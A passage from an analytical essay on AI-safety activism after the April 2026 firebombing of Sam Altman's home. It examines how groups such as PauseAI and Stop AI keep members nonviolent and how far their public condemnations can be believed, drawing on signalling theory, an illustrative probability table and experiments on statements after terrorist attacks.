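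The study is weaker evidence about violence. Its "radical" tactics include peaceful civil disobedience, such as sitting down in a road, as well as sabotage, so a simulated protester can turn radical without becoming violent. Innovation can also lead people back from radical tactics to conventional ones. The participants only imagined their activism, and the simulation shows only what follows from the rules its designers chose.

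Still, it points to a difficulty that is worse for movements with a deadline. Campaigners against a motorway who lose a vote can take comfort in having built an organisation for the next one. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within a few years can't take much comfort from that, because he doesn't expect a next time, and slow progress feels to him like no progress. Kirchner said in 2024 that a criminal record didn't matter if everyone was going to be dead soon.

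A nonviolence rule will therefore hold better if the group also gives people achievable goals and peaceful ways to do more. After Kirchner's disappearance, Hall said that Stop AI would offer more hope and less fear, and he proposed a general strike, a goal so ambitious that it could easily become another failure. Valerie Sizemore, one of the group's new leaders, had a more modest aim. She told Goldman that nonviolent organising could "give people something other than violence to do".

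Some activists have chosen tactics that endanger only themselves. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, reported on December 2 that Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. His protest is compatible even with PauseAI's rules on violence and lawbreaking. But a hunger strike also publicly tests whether peaceful sacrifice gets a response, and if the company doesn't respond, the people around him will need to help him decide what to do next.

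## Disavowal: when a condemnation of violence is believed

Most people never see a group train or expel members. They are more likely to see a disavowal, a public statement in which the group condemns an attack and denies any link to it. A sincere group will usually issue one, but a group that secretly approved of the attack would also have good reason to.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. A friend who says a restaurant is closed has no reason to lie. Cheap talk is much less informative when a liar would gain by saying the same thing, as a group that tolerated violence would gain by condemning it.

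A costly signal is an act that is much easier for a sincere group than for an insincere one. The economist Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with a model in which employers can't observe ability directly but can treat a degree as evidence of it, because able students find degrees easier to earn. Reporting a dangerous member to the police can signal sincerity in the same way, because a group that wanted violence would lose a useful member and might expose its plans, while a peaceful group would lose someone it already feared. A full-page newspaper advertisement against violence doesn't show sincerity, however expensive it is, because an insincere group would pay the same price.

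Violence can itself be a signal of sincerity. According to the criminal complaint, the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home wrote that he had to "lead by example" to show he was "fully sincere". Risking decades in prison is good evidence that someone believes AI will kill everyone, but it is not evidence that the belief is true.

### How far a condemnation should change an observer's mind

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a group tolerates violence. Suppose also that 95% of peaceful groups and 80% of tolerant ones would condemn an attack. Far fewer tolerant groups would report a dangerous member, 5% compared with 60% of peaceful ones. The table applies these invented figures to 1,000 groups, 900 peaceful and 100 tolerant.

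| What the observer learns | Peaceful groups that fit | Tolerant groups that fit | Chance that the group tolerates violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| It condemned an attack | 855 | 80 | 9% |
| It stayed silent | 45 | 20 | 31% |
| It reported a dangerous member | 540 | 5 | 1% |
| It knew of a dangerous member and did not report him | 360 | 95 | 21% |

A peaceful group should condemn the attack because silence would make observers much more suspicious, but it should not expect the condemnation to reassure them much. More suspicious observers will be even harder to reassure with words. Someone whose suspicion starts at 50% should move only to 46% after a condemnation, but to 8% after learning that the group reported one of its own members.

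The example assumes that every group is either peaceful or tolerant of violence, though a real group can have sincere leaders and a faction that admires firebombs. It also assumes that the observer hears the condemnation. Someone who misses it will treat the group as silent and become more suspicious. In *Who Thinks Muslim Leaders Should Condemn Terrorism?*, researchers at ISPU, an American institute that studies Muslim communities, doubt that condemnations build much goodwill, because many people still believe that Muslims don't speak out, despite overwhelming evidence that they do.

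A group can send the stronger signal of reporting a dangerous member only if it has one and knows it, and having one is itself a bad sign. If tolerant groups were three times as likely as others to have such a member, learning that a group had one should raise the estimated chance that it tolerates violence from 10% to 25%. If the group then reported him, the estimate would fall to about 3%, well below the original 10%. Stop AI's members did roughly this when they warned the police and AI companies about Sam Kirchner, their co-founder.

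Reports would be weaker evidence if groups learned to exploit them. If 40% of tolerant groups started reporting members they could spare, a report would lower the estimate only to about 7%. A report is therefore more convincing if the group didn't publicize it. Perkins (2026) found that people condemn wrongdoing online mainly when they can do it publicly, before an audience that shares their views. A private call to the police that journalists discover months later is better evidence because the group didn't make it to win approval.

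### The condemnations of April 2026

The Future of Life Institute, the think tank behind the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI development, responded on the day of the attack. In *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible", expressed sympathy for Altman's family, and urged the police to hold those responsible to account. PauseAI had issued its statement by April 12, when The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quoted it. Stop AI posted its account on April 14.

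A quick condemnation is weak evidence of sincerity, because a press officer can write one in ten minutes whatever his employer thinks. A long silence might suggest that leaders were waiting to see how the public reacted, but a two-day delay isn't long for a group that has to check two years of a stranger's messages.

Disclosure is harder to fake than condemnation. PauseAI could have said only that the suspect was not a member, but it also disclosed that its moderators had warned him and that some of his messages had been deleted, which made the group look worse. A group with something to hide would find it risky to publish such details, since investigators could compare them with the server's records. However, commentators had already connected the suspect with PauseAI, so the group revealed less than if it had come forward first. Stop AI disclosed that he had visited its forum, but its account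 also showed its moderators giving him the right answer.

Aguirre mentioned no links, though his institute is PauseAI's largest single funder, as Goldman reported five days after the attack. The funding connects the institute only distantly to a man who posted on a public server, and the institute may not have known about his posts on the first day. But it could easily have added a sentence about the funding later.

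The groups also gave different reasons for rejecting violence. Aguirre's were entirely moral, and PauseAI called violence "antithetical to everything we stand for". Stop AI's Valerie Sizemore told reporters that "violence will not help", according to Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026). She also hoped that this would be "the icebreaking moment" that got everyone to listen to the public. She was urging nonviolent action, but a suspicious listener could take the second remark to mean that a firebomb might do some good.

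Zvi Mowshowitz called the violence immoral, illegal and ineffective. Platformer's columnist, who reports on the industry and doesn't speak for the movement, also called it "morally wrong" and "completely ineffectual".

### Can any wording satisfy the critics?

Critics often complain that wording like Sizemore's does not rule out violence that would work. The complaint is weak, but a speaker can answer it in one sentence by adding that violence is also wrong.

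Defenders reply that no condemnation will satisfy their critics. Mowshowitz describes people who attack a condemnation for not being loud enough or for using the wrong words. If the speaker says violence is both wrong and useless, they object that he didn't promise to condemn it if it were useful. Mowshowitz compares them to someone who asks, "would you still love me if I was a worm?" and is angry at having had to ask. Other critics assert that every condemnation is public relations.

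Those who dismiss every condemnation should also stop treating silence as suspicious. If groups that tolerate violence condemn attacks as often as peaceful groups do, an observer learns nothing from either a condemnation or silence. In the example above, 93.5% of groups condemn the attack, which lowers the estimated chance that a group tolerates violence to 8.6%, and 6.5% stay silent, which raises it to 30.8%. The average of the two results, weighted by how often each happens, is the original 10%. The average matches the original estimate whatever numbers the observer starts with. A critic who finds silence damning must therefore give a condemnation at least a little credit. Hardly anyone is reassured by silence, but a critic who thinks that condemning violence is a sign of guilt should be.

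The moral and practical reasons for rejecting violence also support each other. In *Terrorism is bad actually*, the blogger nablatheta argues that terrorism fails largely because people rightly punish it, to uphold the principle that we should settle conflicts with words. If so, people who say violence "wouldn't work" are partly describing a moral rule that the public enforces. But public punishment doesn't always make violence fail. ETA's killings probably helped to stop the nuclear plant at Lemóniz, and opponents of the plant who had rejected violence only as ineffective would have had little argument left against it.

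### Experiments on what leaders say after an attack

The most relevant experiments concern Muslim leaders, whom journalists and politicians often ask to respond to attacks by extremists. Lane, Saleem and Noor, in *Damned If You Do, Damned If You Don’t*, tested such responses on about 1,200 non-Muslim Americans in three experiments. Participants read a news article about either a real attack, in Brussels or Orlando in 2016, or an invented one in Oslo. The article quoted a Muslim American leader who either expressed empathy for the victims or did not, and who either accepted or denied that Muslims shared responsibility.

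Expressing empathy helped a little. In the Oslo experiment, satisfaction with the response averaged 3.63 out of 5 when the leader expressed empathy and 3.32 when the leader didn't. Trust in Muslims was also slightly higher. The Brussels experiment found a similar gain in satisfaction, but in the Orlando experiment the differences in satisfaction and trust could have been due to chance.

Accepting responsibility was riskier. It improved satisfaction only in the Brussels experiment, and in all three experiments it made readers more likely to think the leader was speaking out of collective guilt. Only the Oslo experiment measured how much readers blamed Muslim Americans for the invented attack, in which no Muslim Americans had taken part. Accepting responsibility had no significant overall effect on blame, but readers who saw more guilt in the statement blamed Muslim Americans more.

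Lane and colleagues compared different kinds of statement but did not report results for people who read none, so their experiments can't show whether condemning an attack is better than saying nothing.

*Navigating the Aftermath* (Hegner, Schilling and colleagues, 2025) used real statements that Muslim organisations issued after the 2016 attack in Berlin. Emphasising a commitment to society improved opinions of the organisation more than distancing it from the attacker did. This is weaker evidence about cause, because participants judged for themselves how much commitment each statement showed, and people who already liked an organisation may have seen more commitment in its statement.

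PauseAI used more than half of its statement to explain why it exists and to defend peaceful campaigning. Mowshowitz thought some of this could inflame the situation for little gain. The Berlin study suggests that describing an organisation's good work can help, but PauseAI mostly described its cause, which people who fear AI less are likely to dispute.

Harsh criticism from inside a group can increase the blame it receives. Bruneau and colleagues tested messages about collective blame on 1,765 non-Muslim Americans. Some watched an interview in which a Syrian-born woman attacked Islam as backward and violent. They rated Muslims' responsibility for the Brussels airport attack at 40 out of 100, compared with 30 among people who saw no video. She condemned a whole religion rather than an attack, so the closest equivalent would be an AI safety advocate saying that the movement naturally produces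 killers.

Statements condemning violence may be less persuasive than Bruneau's exercise, in which people first consider whether they blame other groups in the same way. In the later study in Spain, people who had done the exercise averaged 16 on a measure of blame, against 44 for the comparison group, according to the British Psychological Society. After a year, the difference was only a trend.

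*Does Violent Protest Backfire?* reports an experiment with 800 people, based on violent confrontations involving white nationalists. Violence by one group increased support for groups that people saw as opposing it. Moderates might gain in the same way by visibly opposing their own violent fringe. But the groups in the experiment were enemies, whereas a moderate and a firebomber may want the same law, so onlookers may not see them as opponents.

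### Restraint in language

Years of restrained language are harder to fake than a condemnation, which a group can write in an afternoon, because the language accumulates before anyone knows that there will be an attack. Restraint also means giving up the attention and followers that angry words attract, which is easier for a peaceful group than for one that wants followers angry enough to act.

Mowshowitz wants advocates to stop calling people "murderers" or "evil", even if they think the words are accurate. He also wants them to stop saying that AI companies "brought this on themselves", or that violence is the "inevitable result" of failing to stop them. He accepts very alarming claims about the technology, such as calling an advanced AI a weapon of mass destruction or giving an estimate of the chance of extinction. He also accepts advocates saying flatly that one event will lead to another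 if they are more than about 90% confident.

One reader objected that it is strange to separate cause from blame, since courts jail drunk drivers who kill people without meaning to. That is a fair point about ethics, but Mowshowitz's rule is about what to say in public. An engineer told that her work could kill everyone can ask for the argument and try to answer it. If someone calls her a murderer, she is more likely to stop listening, and an unstable stranger who hears the accusation may decide that she deserves punishment.

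Hostility may do harm even if nobody becomes violent. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* warns that enmity could lead to conflict and then to catastrophe, but accepts that the benefits of open argument may outweigh this harm. The risk is plausible because AI companies and their critics would have to cooperate on any agreement to slow down.

The rule against calling violence "inevitable" is the hardest to apply, because people have a legitimate reason to discuss what causes violence. The extremism researcher Mauro Lubrano told Goldman that the Luddites, English textile workers who opposed new machinery in the 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns. The same explanation can sound like a threat when it comes from an organisation that wants concessions. PauseAI came close to this when it warned that without peaceful movements, desperate people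 would act alone.

Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, asks for more restraint than Mowshowitz does. In Tech Policy Press in July 2026, she argued that people who expect an apocalypse tolerate more risk, which makes them more willing to support or commit extreme acts. She compared this to Islamic State's use of end-times prophecies to justify brutality. She still wants AI companies to be open about the dangers, but says they must avoid "doomerism" and rely on facts rather than fear.

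Her own evidence suggests that the effect is small. She cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans, or about 100 million adults, believed they were living in the end times, and almost none of them attack anybody. Islamic State also ordered its followers to kill, which AI safety groups don't do. And the advice to use facts rather than fear does little to help someone who thinks the facts are frightening.

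The main objection is that Abrams is asking such people to hide what they believe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, has faced similar requests. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI described advice to be more diplomatic and to preserve its credibility for later by avoiding strange-sounding claims, but it chose to keep speaking bluntly. If a group spoke mildly in public and a leaked e-mail showed its leaders expected everyone to die, outsiders would reasonably wonder what else it was hiding, including its real opinion of violence.

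Mowshowitz's rule mostly avoids this problem, because advocates can keep their predictions and give up only the accusations. Someone who believes an executive is knowingly gambling with every child's life would still have to keep part of that opinion private. Members of the British House of Commons are under a similar limit, as they can attack each other's policies but may not call one another liars.

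Any rule about warnings would also have to cover AI companies, whose leaders supplied most of Abrams's examples. Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to the existence of civilization. In September 2026, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both called for AI development to slow down, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Three days earlier, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) quoted a researcher who had just left Anthropic as saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". A senior colleague publicly agreed. Many more people hear executives than protesters, so if such warnings are too dangerous for protesters to repeat, they are also too dangerous for executives.

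Supporters of faster development would have to give up the word "murderer" too. Mowshowitz says that some of them have applied it to anyone who delays AI, because AI might cure deadly diseases, and that some have called for violence against AI's opponents.

### What a disavowal can cost

A group can hardly deny an accusation without repeating it. PauseAI quoted the phrase "PauseAI activist" to reject it, and The Decoder passed the denial on to readers who may never have seen the original claim. Aguirre avoided this by not mentioning any link, but PauseAI would have looked evasive if it had done the same, because the suspect had used its server. PauseAI could have given the facts about his 34 messages without repeating the label.

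Disavowals also take time. PauseAI's Holly Elmore was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. She told Goldman she then had to switch between work she was proud of and questions about a man who had little to do with her group.

Accepting collective blame is a more serious danger. Some Muslim leaders worry that taking responsibility for extremists strengthens the false belief that all Muslims are responsible for terrorism, and the experiments give some support to this worry. A group can express sympathy for the victims and admit its own mistakes, such as a warning its moderators ignored, without apologising for a crime it had no part in.

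Condemning an attack on someone's home seldom divides a peaceful movement. The AI safety advocates whom nablatheta knows all condemn violence, even those who agree on little else. Divisions are more likely when leaders also condemn civil disobedience or angry language, or exclude people for their politics, as the anti-nuclear group SANE did with communists. Sacrifices are more convincing than words, so a leader may be tempted to expel someone just to impress outsiders. Expelling a peaceful troublemaker would be unfair to him and poor evidence of nonviolence, because a group that tolerated violence could do it just as easily.

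Regularly condemning attacks can also create an obligation to continue. A group that condemns three attacks and ignores a fourth will face questions, even if the fourth had nothing to do with its cause. Silence was damaging in the example because 95% of peaceful groups would have spoken. If an anarchist burns a power cable to protest against surveillance, perhaps only 20% of AI safety groups would comment, whether they are peaceful or tolerate violence, so an observer would learn nothing from silence. A group could announce in advance that it will respond when a suspect has used its forums or cited its warnings, so that nobody reads anything into its silence about other crimes.
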